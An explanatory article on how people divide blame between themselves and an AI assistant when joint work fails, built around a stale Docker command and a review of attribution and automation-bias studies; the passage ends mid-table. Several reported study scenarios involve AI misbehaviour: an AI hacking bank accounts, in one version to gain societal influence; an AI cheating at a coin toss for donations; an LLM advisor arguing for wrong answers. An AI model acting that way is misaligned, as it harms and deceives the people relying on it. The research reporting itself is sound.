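# Who gets blamed when human-AI teams fail, and how an assistant should signal its own fault

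## Faults, blame and the people who assign it

When a person and an AI assistant fail at a task together, someone decides what went wrong and who caused it. Psychologists use the term "attribution" for a person's view of what or who caused an outcome. Depending on the attribution, the person may change their own habits, stop trusting the assistant, file a complaint, or repair something that was never broken. Failures in technical troubleshooting are hard to attribute because a wrong instruction from the assistant and a mistake by the person typing can produce the same message on the screen.

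### A command that changed its spelling

Docker runs programs in isolated packages called containers, and its Compose tool starts several containers together. Suppose a user knows that the current command is `docker compose`, with a space, but an AI assistant with older training data tells them to run `docker-compose`, with a hyphen. The user assumes the assistant knows better and types it. The terminal prints "command not found". The assistant then suggests that the Docker installation is broken, and the user starts reinstalling Docker even though it was working.

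The user in this example is invented, but the command's history is real. Docker released the first version of Compose in 2014, and people ran it as `docker-compose`, with a hyphen. The second version, announced in 2020, uses a space instead. Docker's *Announcing Compose V2 General Availability* (2022) made the new version the standard in the company's documentation and marked the old one for retirement. Docker later set June 2023 as the end of support for the old version. Version 5, released in 2025, keeps the space. Tutorials and forum answers written over most of a decade therefore use the hyphen, and they were correct when they were written. A model that learned the command from them has stale knowledge, which means it learned something that was once true but has since changed.

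Whether the old spelling fails depends on the machine. Recent versions of Docker Desktop, Docker's package for personal computers, translate the hyphenated command into the new one by default. Docker also still offers a legacy standalone download that works only with the hyphen. If the command fails after installation, Docker advises users to check the path, the list of folders where the system looks for programs. So "command not found" is weak evidence of stale advice, because a folder missing from a settings file can also produce it.

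### Fault, blame, responsibility, liability

The fault is the error that caused the failure, whatever anyone believes afterwards. In the story, the assistant was at fault twice, first for a stale command and then for a wrong diagnosis of the result.

Small changes to the story move the fault elsewhere. If the assistant gives the right command and the user types the hyphen out of habit, the fault is the user's. If the machine has the standalone version, so that the hyphen is correct, but the path lacks the right folder, the fault lies in the environment, meaning the software, hardware, network and settings they work in. The fault can also lie in the communication between them, even when neither has said anything false. This happens if the user doesn't mention that the machine is a bare Linux server and the assistant, without asking, assumes a desktop installation on which both spellings run.

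It is sometimes hard to tell an environment fault from a maintenance error. In April 2024 the WordPress developer swissspidy (2024) reported in *Build/Test Tools* that GitHub, which runs automated tests for many software projects, had begun removing the old version of Compose from its machines, causing every Docker-based test run to fail. A week later, GitHub (2024) published a notice giving July 9 as the removal date. From the project's side this looks like an environment fault, since a working script stopped running though nobody had changed it. But Docker had marked the old version for retirement two years before, so a stricter judge could call it a maintenance error.

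Blame is the judgement that someone deserves criticism for a failure, and it may not match the fault. For example, a user may think "I must have broken my setup" when the assistant made the error. In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) point out that blame needs grounds in a way that other moral judgements do not. People accept it when someone calls an act wrong without being able to explain why, but not when someone calls a person blameworthy without an explanation.

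"Responsibility" is more ambiguous. Malle and colleagues leave the word out of their theory as "hopelessly equivocal", because researchers have used it to mean causing an event, intending it, having a duty to prevent it, and blame itself. Lewry and Lombrozo (2026), writing about social inequality, classify the meanings as causal or moral and as backward-looking or forward-looking. The assistant may be causally responsible for the failed command while the user, who owns the computer, is responsible for getting the project running again. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which compares the classic theories, adds that an excuse can lower blame for an act without lowering responsibility for it. A survey figure for "responsibility" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what question the researchers asked.

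Liability is a legal duty to pay for or repair harm. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* that an AI system is not a legal person under American tort law, the law of civil wrongs. It cannot be a defendant or compensate anyone, so a claim has to be against a human or a company. A negligence claim generally has to show a duty, a breach of it, a factual cause, a close enough connection to the injury, and damages. Losing an afternoon to reinstalling Docker is unlikely to meet these requirements, even if someone is blamed for it. Nguyen and colleagues use "blame" and "fault" interchangeably for what jurors find, so their numbers measure jurors' judgements, not the errors behind them. Ordinary people also seem to distinguish somewhat between liability and blame. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, a 2021 study of AI advisers in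 bail decisions, perceived causation could explain why respondents blamed AI and human advisers alike, but not their views on liability.

It also matters whether the person judging took part in the joint work or is an outside observer, such as a manager, a juror or a survey respondent. The user in the story remembers having known the right command, while a manager who reads the ticket sees two hours spent reinstalling Docker. Some experiments fall between the two. For example, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked some respondents to imagine that they had worked with an AI on bank loans. These respondents took a participant's point of view but had no memory of the work or stake in the result.

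### How people explain a failure

Attribution theory, the study of how ordinary people explain events and behaviour, goes back to psychologist Fritz Heider's 1958 book, *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations*. Most later researchers took from it a contrast between causes in the person and causes in the situation. Malle and Ickes (2000) argue that this was at least partly a misreading. Heider cared more about whether people see an act as intended. He also distinguished why someone succeeded or failed from why they did what they did, two questions that later work merged.

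When a command fails, people mainly ask why it failed, since nobody meant it to. With an AI assistant, they also ask about motive ("why did it tell me that?"). People need little prompting to ask such questions. In 1944 Heider and his student Marianne Simmel showed viewers a film of moving geometric figures, and nearly all of them described it in terms of fights, love and reunions. Malle and Ickes point out that Heider had planned the film as a story about a bully and a pair of lovers, so the viewers were partly picking up what he had put there. Still, an assistant that writes fluent sentences gives people far more to interpret than a moving triangle does.

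Harold Kelley, an American psychologist, gave the search for causes a rule in 1967. People assign an effect to the possible cause that comes and goes with it, and they make three comparisons to find out which that is. Applied to the hyphen, they run as follows:

- **Consensus:** do other people get the same error from this command?
- **Distinctiveness:** does this user get the error only from this command, or from every Docker command?
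- **Consistency:** does the command fail every time?

If everyone who runs the command gets the error, and this user gets it from no other command, the command is probably at fault and the installation is probably fine. But applying this rule requires repeated observations. A user working alone has seen only one failure and can't see anyone else's, so they have to rely on prior assumptions about Docker, the assistant and their own competence.

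Several known tendencies distort those assumptions. Self-serving bias is the habit of taking credit for success and blaming failure on other people or circumstances. On its own, it would lead the user to blame the assistant, but Nyilasy and colleagues found that people took more responsibility for an ambiguous error when their imagined teammate was an AI than when it was a human. The actor-observer difference is the idea that people explain their own conduct by the situation and other people's by character, so the user blames the instructions while the manager calls the user careless. When Malle pooled the published studies in 2006, the average difference was close to zero, though textbooks had long treated the effect as settled. The expected pattern did hold for negative events, which include the failures discussed here.

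Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice over one's own correct judgement or other evidence. It acts before any failure occurs. In the story, it explains why the user typed the hyphen.

### From cause to blame

Finding a cause does not yet produce blame. The Path Model of Blame, the centre of Malle and colleagues' theory, describes what people ask in between. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) had earlier set out much the same sequence as numbered steps. For a harm that nobody intended it goes like this:

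1. Someone notices an event that breaks a norm. The norm need not be a moral one. Malle and colleagues expect the same process when a person dresses wrongly for the opera, only with less pressure to justify the criticism.
2. They ask whether an agent, a person or a group, caused the event. If none did, they may be angry or worried, but they have nobody to blame.
3. They ask whether the agent meant it. For an intended act they would go on to the agent's reasons. For an unintended one they turn to prevention.
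4. They ask whether the agent *should* have prevented it. This is obligation, and it often comes with a role: drivers must look out for pedestrians.
5. They ask whether the agent *could* have prevented it. This is capacity, and it covers both foreseeing the event and being able to stop it.

Only if they find, or silently assume, both obligation and capacity do they blame.

The assistant's instruction caused the error, though unintentionally. The assistant is supposed to supply commands that work, and it could have prevented the failure by asking which version the user had or by mentioning both spellings. By these steps, people would blame the assistant, provided that they accept an AI as an agent one can blame. Malle and colleagues require that such an agent be able to understand norms and adjust its behaviour to them, which is why nobody blames an infant. People differ on whether software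 qualifies. In a study by Nguyen and colleagues, about a third of the mock jurors assigned some of the fault to the AI system itself.

The user can also be blamed. They typed the command, they have some duty to look after their own machine, and they could have prevented the failure because they knew the right spelling. That knowledge shows the assistant was wrong, but it also makes the user easier to blame. In three experiments, *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation* found that people rate an actor with relevant knowledge as more of a cause than an ignorant one who did the same thing, because it is easier to imagine how the knowledgeable actor might have avoided the outcome. A novice who had never heard of `docker compose` would probably get less blame, both from the manager and from themselves.

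Malle and colleagues tested the order of the model's steps by telling people about a bad event and letting them ask for more information. People mostly asked about causes first, then about intent once they knew an agent was involved, and then about reasons if the act was deliberate. If the event was unintended, they often asked about prevention, but also about background details. When the researchers instead offered each type of information, the predicted order held even with two seconds to decide. The evidence is weakest on obligation, because most studies use stories in which the duty is obvious. There is little direct evidence on what happens when the duty is in doubt, as it often is with AI assistants.

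*Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* (Alicke, 2000) offers a rival account, in which people react to a harmful event immediately and, if the reaction is unfavourable, review the evidence in a way that supports blame. Malle and colleagues accept that emotion and motive play a part, so the dispute is largely over whether people judge before or after they collect facts. An early and accurate account of the cause should change whom they blame if they collect facts first, but if they judge first, it arrives too late and they will pick from it what supports their judgement. The experiments on question order favour Malle's version for strangers reading about an event, but they are weaker evidence about a tired user whose command has just failed for the third time.

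Other people normally discourage unfounded blame. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later paper on the same model, argues that communities expect critics to produce evidence, and that this standard drops when the target has low status, the critic is anonymous or the exchange happens online. A user alone with an assistant nearly meets all three conditions, and nobody will ask them for evidence if they blame the assistant or themselves.

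### Two opposite mistakes

A user can lose confidence in something they knew correctly because the assistant contradicted it or its advice failed. The Docker story is an example of this misplaced self-doubt. The reinstallation takes time and may wipe out settings that worked. The longer-lasting harm is that the user now holds a false belief about the command and will defer to the assistant sooner next time. The company behind the assistant learns nothing, because a user who thinks the mistake was theirs has no reason to report it.

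Users can also make the opposite mistake and blame the AI for their own error. For example, the assistant writes `docker compose`, but the user types the old `docker-compose` out of habit and concludes that the assistant gives bad instructions. They keep the habit, so the command fails again, and they discount sound advice later, perhaps when they badly need it. If they file a report, an engineer looks for a defect that does not exist. This mistake tends to be easier to correct, because a user who wrongly accuses the assistant says so, whereas one who wrongly doubts themselves may apologise and carry on with the reinstallation.

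## Predicting whom people will blame

Experiments on whether people blame the AI or its user seem to contradict each other, mostly because they differed in what respondents knew about who did what and in how the researchers let them answer. In 2026 one team found that people hold a human more responsible when their partner is an AI than when it is another human. Another team found that people blamed an AI far more than the person using it.

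### Scapegoats, robots and cars

In one of the oldest experiments, *Are Computers Scapegoats?* (1998), Youngme Moon and Clifford Nass had people complete a task with a computer and then explain the result. People blamed the computer less for failure, and gave it more credit for success, when its personality was like their own. *Users taking the blame?*, a study of service robots, cites several experiments that found the self-serving bias with newer machines too.

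Kim and Hinds (2006), in *Who Should I Blame?*, varied how independently a robot acted in a laboratory task. The more autonomous the robot was, the more credit and blame people gave it, and the less they gave themselves and the other people involved. When the robot explained its behaviour, people blamed one another less but blamed the robot just as much. In a later study summarised by Stedtler and Leventi (2025) in *Who is responsible?*, people blamed a robot without autonomy about as much as they blamed the surroundings, and an autonomous robot almost as much as the human. But the same review also cites an experiment in which people attributed more responsibility to partners who seemed to have less agency.

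Self-driving cars then became the standard example. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, described crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. Respondents blamed whichever one had erred more, but if both had erred, they blamed the machine less. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, instead compared a car driving itself with a human driver and found that people blamed the automated vehicle more, however difficult the situation.

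The two car results are consistent if people judge a machine strictly when it drives alone and more leniently when a human could have stepped in. People also seem to give too little weight to whether the human really could have stepped in. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert et al., 2022) found that people blame drivers of these vehicles even for crashes they could not reasonably avoid. Some writers call the driver's position the moral crumple zone.

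### An AI partner and an unexplained mistake

The four studies by Nyilasy and colleagues test whom people blame when nobody knows who caused a failure. The participants, 1,801 English-speaking adults from an online panel, read about a two-member team that processed bank loans. Half read about a human working with an AI system, and half about a human working with a colleague. An internal audit found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay, but the story didn't show which member had caused it. Participants divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, where higher numbers assigned more of it to the human they were judging.

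| Study | Who the respondent judged | Score with an AI partner | Score with a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | Themselves | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2 (602 people), serious harm | An employee | 64.6 or 65.6 | 51.4 |
| 2, minor harm | An employee | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 (296 people) | Themselves | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4 (601 people) | Themselves | 55.6 | 45.3 |
| 4 | An employee called Jo | 64.1 | 55.1 |

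The gaps range from 7 points to 13 or 14. The upper figure is uncertain because the paper gives two values for one of the averages. The direction is the same in every comparison, including those in which respondents were judging themselves and had reason to blame the AI.

These scores show that people assign more responsibility to the human when the partner is an AI, but they don't show that people excuse the AI. In the first study, the average answer with an AI partner was still just short of the midpoint. People also disagreed widely about teams that included an AI. When two employees had caused serious harm together, most people split responsibility almost evenly, and the standard deviation (how far answers typically lie from the average) was about 11 points. With an AI on the team, it was about 23. A designer who relies on the average will therefore be wrong about many individual users.

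Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the shift to perceived autonomy. People assume that an AI works within limits set by others, so the human beside it looks like the one who could have questioned or overruled the decision. In the second study, respondents used a slider to compare how freely the two team members could act. The human scored about 70 beside an AI and 53 beside a colleague. In the statistical model, this difference accounted for about 5 of the 12 points that an AI partner added to the human's responsibility, leaving more than half of the effect unexplained. Respondents rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have chosen a rating to justify their earlier answer.

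Two other explanations did worse. One was that AI makes workers feel replaceable, so they accept blame to show their worth. But respondents with an AI partner felt no more threatened than the others, and those who felt threatened took less responsibility. The other was that people don't hold an AI responsible because they see no mind in it. Respondents did see less of a mind in the AI than in a colleague, but how much mind they saw did not predict how they divided the responsibility.

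All four studies used imagined bank work, so the respondents had no real stake in the outcome. Nyilasy and colleagues also did not preregister the studies, meaning they did not publicly commit to their hypotheses and analyses in advance, but four similar results make a fluke unlikely.

### An AI that chose the crime

A few weeks earlier, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) had reported what looks like the opposite result. Fifty people read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts after a user asked it to make money. They rated the AI and the user separately from 0 to 100, giving the AI 78 for blame and the user 45. They also considered the AI more of a cause of the losses (80 versus 42) and better able to foresee them (68 versus 38).

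A second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself. When the user told the AI to hack the accounts, the blame reversed, to 87 for the user and 47 for the AI. When the user asked only for money and the AI thought of hacking, the AI got 74 and the user 50. In a third version, the AI also set the goal, because it wanted money to gain influence over society. The blame hardly changed (73 for the AI and 49 for the user), even though this AI was far more autonomous and alarming. Blame depended on who chose the harmful step, and any further independence on the AI's part made little difference.

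Responsibility shifted more gradually in a legal example. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (2026), 300 people judged a legal decision in which an AI played a small, moderate or large part. On scales from 1 to 7, the human's responsibility fell from 5.6 to 4.4 to 3.9 as the AI's part grew, while the AI's rose from 2.0 to 3.2 to 4.8. The AI's rating rose more than the human's fell, so responsibility did not simply move from one to the other. However, this experiment concerned responsibility for a decision, and the descriptions told people fairly directly how much authority the human had kept.

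### Why both results can be right

In the bank story, nobody knows who erred, so respondents must rely on assumptions about who was in charge. In the hacking story, they know that the AI chose to commit a crime and that the user asked for something harmless. Only respondents with a very strong belief in human responsibility would blame the user more than the AI.

The two research teams also used different measures and comparisons. Nyilasy and colleagues used a single slider, so assigning less responsibility to the AI meant assigning more to the human. Carro and Lagnado used separate scales, so respondents could blame both parties heavily or neither. Nyilasy and colleagues compared a human working with an AI to a human working with a colleague, whereas Carro and Lagnado's first experiment compared an AI to its user. People can blame an AI more than its user and still blame it less than they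 would blame a human who did the same thing.

Carro and Lagnado's third experiment suggests that they do. It swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. Setting those answers beside the earlier ones gives the average blame for a human and an AI in the same role:

| What the agent did | Blame if human | Blame if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the other to hack accounts | 87 | 57 |
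| Hacked accounts on the other's orders | 87 | 47 |
| Asked the other only to make money | 50 | 26 |
| Asked to make money, chose to hack | 94 | 74 |

The human gets 20 to 40 points more blame in every role, which agrees with the findings of Nyilasy and colleagues. Separately recruited groups read the two versions, and the group that read the swapped version was about seven years older on average, so the exact gaps are somewhat uncertain.

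Another set of experiments did not find this human penalty. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, gave 628 people stories about driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine each acted independently. Respondents blamed whichever had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was the human or the machine. The results most likely differ because the agents in these stories did not take instructions from each other. When one does instruct the other, a person who robs a bank because a computer said to has an especially poor excuse, while people may doubt that an AI can refuse an order at all. The studies agree that if people can see who did the wrong thing, they put most of the blame on that party.

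Earlier findings vary in much the same way. Carro and Lagnado's review includes experiments in which people held the AI more responsible in everyday collaboration, blamed human and AI about equally in healthcare, and blamed a farm robot less than a person or company that had made the same decision. Someone who cited only one of these results could reach very different conclusions about how people blame machines, depending on which one they chose.

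### When the AI advises and the person acts

A chat assistant usually recommends something and the user carries it out, so the user is the last to act before the failure. When one human orders another to do harm, people tend to see the one who carries it out as more of a cause than the one who gave the order. Carro and Lagnado found something similar when they divided their AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that performed it. In the version where the user had asked only for money, the tool got more blame than the model, 79 against 70. But when a human orders an AI to do harm, people mostly blame the human, even though the AI acts last. Acting last seems to attract blame as long as the agent looks free to refuse. A user who pastes in an assistant's command acts last and was free to refuse, so people will probably blame them.

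The closest experiments to this situation are two studies by Mara, Leichtmann and colleagues, in which a total of 911 people judged whether mushrooms in photographs were edible, with help from an AI app called Forestly. Participants then read a fictional scenario in which they had trusted a wrong recommendation from the app and given a friend a poisonous mushroom. They rated how much they blamed each party on a scale from 1 to 7.

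In the first study, with 410 people, respondents blamed themselves more than the AI, at roughly 5.4 against 3.9. In the second, with 501, they blamed both almost equally, at 4.7 for themselves and 4.6 for the AI. The second study changed the description of the accident slightly, making the friend a mushroom enthusiast who might have been expected to notice, and some respondents thought he should have checked what he was eating. Both results suggest that people who act on bad advice from an AI hold themselves at least partly responsible.

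In the second mushroom study, how much people blamed themselves was unrelated to how much they blamed the AI (a correlation of 0.01). Meier and colleagues, by contrast, found that the more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other. A wrong recommendation and a careless decision to trust it can both be faults, so a user who agrees that the assistant gave bad advice may go on blaming themselves just as much.

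Explanations don't reliably change whom people blame. In the first mushroom study, one group saw which parts of each photograph had influenced the app's output, along with similar example images. They blamed the AI a little less than the group without explanations did (3.7 against 4.2), but they did not blame themselves significantly more. The second study tested three kinds of explanation separately, and none changed how much people blamed the AI.

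People can also hold an AI partly responsible because it gave advice, even when it has apparently done its job. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked 746 people to rate the responsibility of a driver and an AI warning system on a scale from −100 to 100. In the stories with a crash, people rated the driver 28 points lower and the AI 47 points higher when the system was active than when it was inactive. They still rated the driver 68 points above the AI. It did not matter whether the system spoke or made the steering wheel vibrate. Respondents divided responsibility this way even though they agreed that the AI was just a tool.

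Longin and colleagues then removed the word "AI" from the same stories and gave them to 194 other people. These participants no longer assigned the tool any responsibility for the crash. The driver's average responsibility rating was 17 points lower when the tool was active, but the main statistical model did not confirm that difference. Calling something AI appears to be enough to make people treat it as a possible culprit, at least for a device that warns a driver.

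### Judging a failure in one's own work

In the largest experiments, participants imagine a failure. Experiments in which participants actually fail are the most relevant to someone with a broken installation, but they are smaller and their results are less consistent.

*College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026) comes closest to ordinary chatbot use. In the study, 342 students at a university in China worked through reasoning and information tasks. A third worked alone, a third could consult ChatGPT, and a third consulted ChatGPT and then answered a short reflection prompt before settling on an answer. Everyone recorded a first answer before any AI was involved. At the end, they received feedback and explained their successes and errors.

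Students who used ChatGPT without the reflection prompt accepted 62 per cent of its incorrect advice, yet they still explained the results in a self-serving way, scoring 0.42 on Ren's index of attribution bias. The prompt cut these figures to 40 per cent and 0.21. The self-serving pattern is the reverse of the one in the bank studies, where people took on more responsibility when working with an AI. The difference is probably due to feedback. Ren's students had seen what ChatGPT recommended and learned which answers were wrong, so they could often blame it for a specific error. The imagined bank employees learned only that their team had failed.

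*Do We Blame it on the Machine?* (Jia, Wu and Sundar, 2022) hid the cause of the outcome from participants. It sent 31 students on a treasure hunt with a navigation app introduced as an intelligent teammate. A final report then randomly ranked them first or 68th out of 74, regardless of what they had done. Winning or losing had no statistically significant effect on how much of the outcome they attributed to themselves or to the app, though the effect on themselves came close. Less sociable students took more credit after winning than after losing, as the self-serving bias predicts, but contrary to that bias, they saw less intention in the app after a loss. With 31 people, such patterns could easily be chance. The questions also measured blame poorly, because they asked whether the app had acted deliberately and whether the student had felt in control.

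People may also correct the wrong thing without accusing anyone. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) describes a naval strategy game in which players commanded aircraft with the help of two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes and saw their score only at the end. The score depended mostly on when they sent aircraft to defend. Yet after a bad game, the 26 players in the analysis often delayed their attack instead of changing their defence.

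Parakh and Feigh interpret this as misplaced blame on one of the advisers. They inferred the blame from what players changed, since they never asked whose fault a loss was, and a player who holds back aircraft after a defeat may just be cautious. But the result arrived long after the decision that caused it, and players adjusted whatever seemed connected to it, much as someone debugging software might reinstall a working copy of Docker.

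Culture may shift all of these results. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* compared a human, a robot and a computer as partners in a task in which people could lose a few hundred yen. All the participants were Japanese, and earlier research found that Japanese people tend to attribute failures to themselves. According to the paper, people elsewhere might therefore attribute more to the robot. Most of the evidence from imagined cases comes from English speakers, so those results may not hold in other cultures either.

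### Observers, and people who know about AI

Observers hold a person more responsible for a failure than the person does. In the fourth study by Nyilasy and colleagues, respondents rated Jo's responsibility at 64 when Jo worked with an AI, but rated their own at 56 in the same position. The gap was about the same when the partner was a colleague. Both ratings were higher with an AI partner than with a colleague, so the AI added to the human's responsibility without changing people's usual tendency to judge themselves less harshly. A manager reading about a failed job will probably hold the employee more responsible than the employee does.

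People can find fault with the user even when an AI's error is absurd. For *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 people without specialist training about seven invented conversations in which an AI misbehaved. In one, it cheated at a coin toss to collect donations. In another, it recommended a Hawaiian hotel inside a volcano and beaches with rainbow-coloured sand. In every scenario, some interviewees faulted the user. They thought the user should have understood what an AI can do, switched to another one, or walked away. More experienced AI users often complained about poor prompting, and one said that the person in the story "did not give clear parameters". The interviews can't show how common this view is.

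A small experiment on expertise suggests the opposite. Gonzalez, Amo and Smith (2026), in *Who Is Responsible When Human-AI Collaboration Fails?*, gave 48 people stories about an analyst who worked with an AI system. Those who considered themselves experts in AI blamed the AI more after an error. Those who believed that automation should work perfectly also blamed the AI more, and they blamed the analyst less. Perhaps people who know AI well blame a user when they can see a badly written request and the AI when they can't. Nobody has tested that explanation, and the two findings rest on only 28 interviews and 48 respondents, so a designer should not assume that expertise shifts blame in either direction.

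Knowing the subject is different from knowing about AI. In the second mushroom study, people who thought they could have recognised the wrong classification blamed themselves more. The correlation was weak (0.17), but it fits the broader finding that people judge a knowledgeable actor more harshly.

### Success, severity and the company behind the AI

Success affects the AI's perceived responsibility more than the human's. When the driver in the study by Longin and colleagues avoided the crash, respondents gave the active warning system as much responsibility as the driver, 86 points more than the system got when the car crashed. The driver's rating was about the same in both cases. This is a good reason for product teams not to use praise after successes to predict blame after failures.

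More serious harm seems to increase blame without changing how people divide it. Nyilasy and colleagues compared falsified financial information with a filing error and found no significant difference in the human's share of responsibility. In the second mushroom study, people who thought the poisoning was more severe blamed both the AI and themselves more. These findings are compatible because a slider that divides responsibility between two parties measures only their shares, not the total blame.

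People also blame those who made the AI. In the second mushroom study, the developers were rated 4.3 out of 7 for blame, not far below the AI, and respondents who blamed the AI heavily usually blamed the developers heavily too (a correlation of 0.63). When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped security tests or ignored their results, participants blamed the user less and the AI about as much as before. Describing the AI as two components had a similar effect. Where the user had asked only for money, the user's blame rating dropped from 50 to 28, though the user had done exactly the same thing. Users who see only a chat window don't see the developer or the components, so they may accept more blame than they otherwise would.

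### A table for predicting blame

The best starting point for predicting blame is what the person judging knows about the cause. In the Docker story, the user knows only that they typed a command from the assistant and that it failed. The mushroom and bank studies suggest that they will take about half of the blame, or more. If they then discover that Docker changed the spelling years ago, they will see the assistant's error and probably shift much of the blame to it, though they may still be annoyed at having followed the advice. This last prediction is an inference, because none of these experiments revealed the cause halfway through and measured how people changed their minds.

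"Fair" in the table means that data from several hundred people or from several experiments support the prediction. "Thin" means the evidence is limited, contradictory or drawn from a similar case.

| Situation | Where blame will probably land | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI chose the harmful step and the user's request was harmless | Mostly on the AI | Carro and Lagnado; Meier and colleagues | Fair, but only imagined cases |
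| The user ordered the harmful step | Mostly on the user | Carro and Lagnado | Fair, but only imagined cases |
| A human and an AI worked as a team and nobody knows who erred | Near an even split when people judge themselves; more on the human when observers judge | Nyilasy and colleagues | Fair, but only imagined bank work |
| The AI gave wrong advice and the user followed it | On both, with the user's share equal or larger | Mara and colleagues | Fair, but the harm was imaginary |
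| An AI warning system was active and the driver still crashed | Mostly on the driver, with some on the AI | Longin and colleagues | Fair, but only for cars |
| The human and the AI both made an error | More on the human | Awad and colleagues | **Thin** outside driving |
| The user did the work and feedback exposed the errors | On the AI, less so if the user reflected before answering | Ren | **Thin**: one university |
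| The user did the work and the cause stayed hidden | Unclear | Jia and colleagues | **Thin**: 31 students, no clear effect |
| The result came late and several AI systems gave advice | Often on the wrong decision | Parakh and Feigh | **Thin**: 26 players, blame inferred |
| The person judging knows a lot about AI | Unclear | Banks; Gonzalez and colleagues | **Thin**: small and contradictory |
| A coding agent, an AI that edits files and runs commands by itself, failed at a harmless request | Probably on the AI | Extended from Carro and Lagnado | **Thin**: no direct test |

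## Noticing when a user gives up correct knowledge

The user in the Docker story knew the right command but typed the wrong one because an assistant told them to. Researchers have counted switches like this since the 1990s, mostly among doctors who use software that suggests diagnoses or prescriptions. Most of these studies find that wrong advice leads people to give up some of their right answers. It is harder to say how many, because the studies calculate their rates differently.

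### Doctors and wrong advice

Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, reviewed the medical experiments and treated the "negative consultation" as the clearest measure. In a negative consultation, a doctor has the right answer, consults the system and ends up with a wrong one. Four studies reported negative consultations in 6 to 11 per cent of cases. In the study with the lowest rate, doctors lost the right diagnosis in 6 per cent of cases but gained it in 12 per cent, so the system still helped overall.

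These rates look low partly because they are shares of all cases, including those where the system was right or the doctor was already wrong. In Goddard's experiment, 26 British general practitioners wrote prescriptions for 20 invented patients, first unaided and then after seeing advice that was wrong 30 per cent of the time. They changed a right answer to a wrong one in 27 of 520 cases, or 5 per cent. But only 156 cases came with wrong advice, so the rate for those cases was 17 per cent. The doctors were also right only about half the time before they saw the advice. If that was equally true of the cases with wrong advice, they gave up roughly a third of the right answers that the software contradicted.

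A doctor who agrees with an AI's wrong diagnosis may not have changed their mind. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who could see an AI's wrong diagnosis gave the same diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57 per cent). When the AI's output was hidden, physicians still matched its wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 (40 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant. Some cases mislead both doctors and software, so a count of people who "followed" bad advice will include many who would have made the same mistake alone.

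This problem also affects the best-known experiment on the subject. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories that guide a patient's next steps. The radiologists believed an AI was suggesting a category for each image. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Diagnostic Imaging reported that the researchers did not compare the results with unaided readings, so nobody knows how many of the radiologists' wrong answers would have been right without the suggestions.

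A smaller experiment with brain scans includes that comparison. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 cases twice, once with an AI's markings and once without. In some cases the AI had wrongly marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. The table shows how often readers at each level of experience answered correctly in the two experiments. For the brain scans, it covers only the cases with these false markings.

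| Reader's experience | Mammograms, right suggestion | Mammograms, wrong suggestion | Brain scans, no AI | Brain scans, false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% | 60% | 47% |
| Much | 82% | 46% | 63% | 63% |

Experience helped in both experiments. Wrong suggestions did not lower the accuracy of the most experienced readers of the brain scans, though each percentage there rests on only 30 readings. The most experienced mammogram readers still did much worse when the suggestion was wrong. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainee radiologists, wrong estimates also reduced the accuracy of early-stage trainees but not of advanced ones.

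Among the general practitioners, too, those with more years in practice changed their prescriptions less often, whether for better or worse. They also gave up fewer correct answers, though that difference was not statistically significant. In Goddard's review, inexperienced users were both the most easily misled by the software and the most improved by it. Telling novices to ignore the advice would therefore protect some of their correct answers but deprive them of many others.

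### Talking people out of an answer

A chat assistant can argue for a suggestion, whereas medical decision support usually just displays one. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, fluent, confident language may make automation bias worse, but none of the studies it covers tested this directly.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested something similar outside medicine. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked whether a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth of the same size is smoother. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

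The advisor was a language model told to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned. Over the first four discussions, it was either always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The instructions warned participants that the advisor might sometimes be wrong. Some groups saw the correct answer on the screen after each discussion, while the others never learned it.

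The table shows how often the AI advisor won the fifth discussion. "Confidence" is how sure participants had been of their own answer beforehand.

| Experiment | Correct answers shown? | Confidence | Fifth piece of advice | After 4 of 4 right | After 2 of 4 right | After 0 of 4 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
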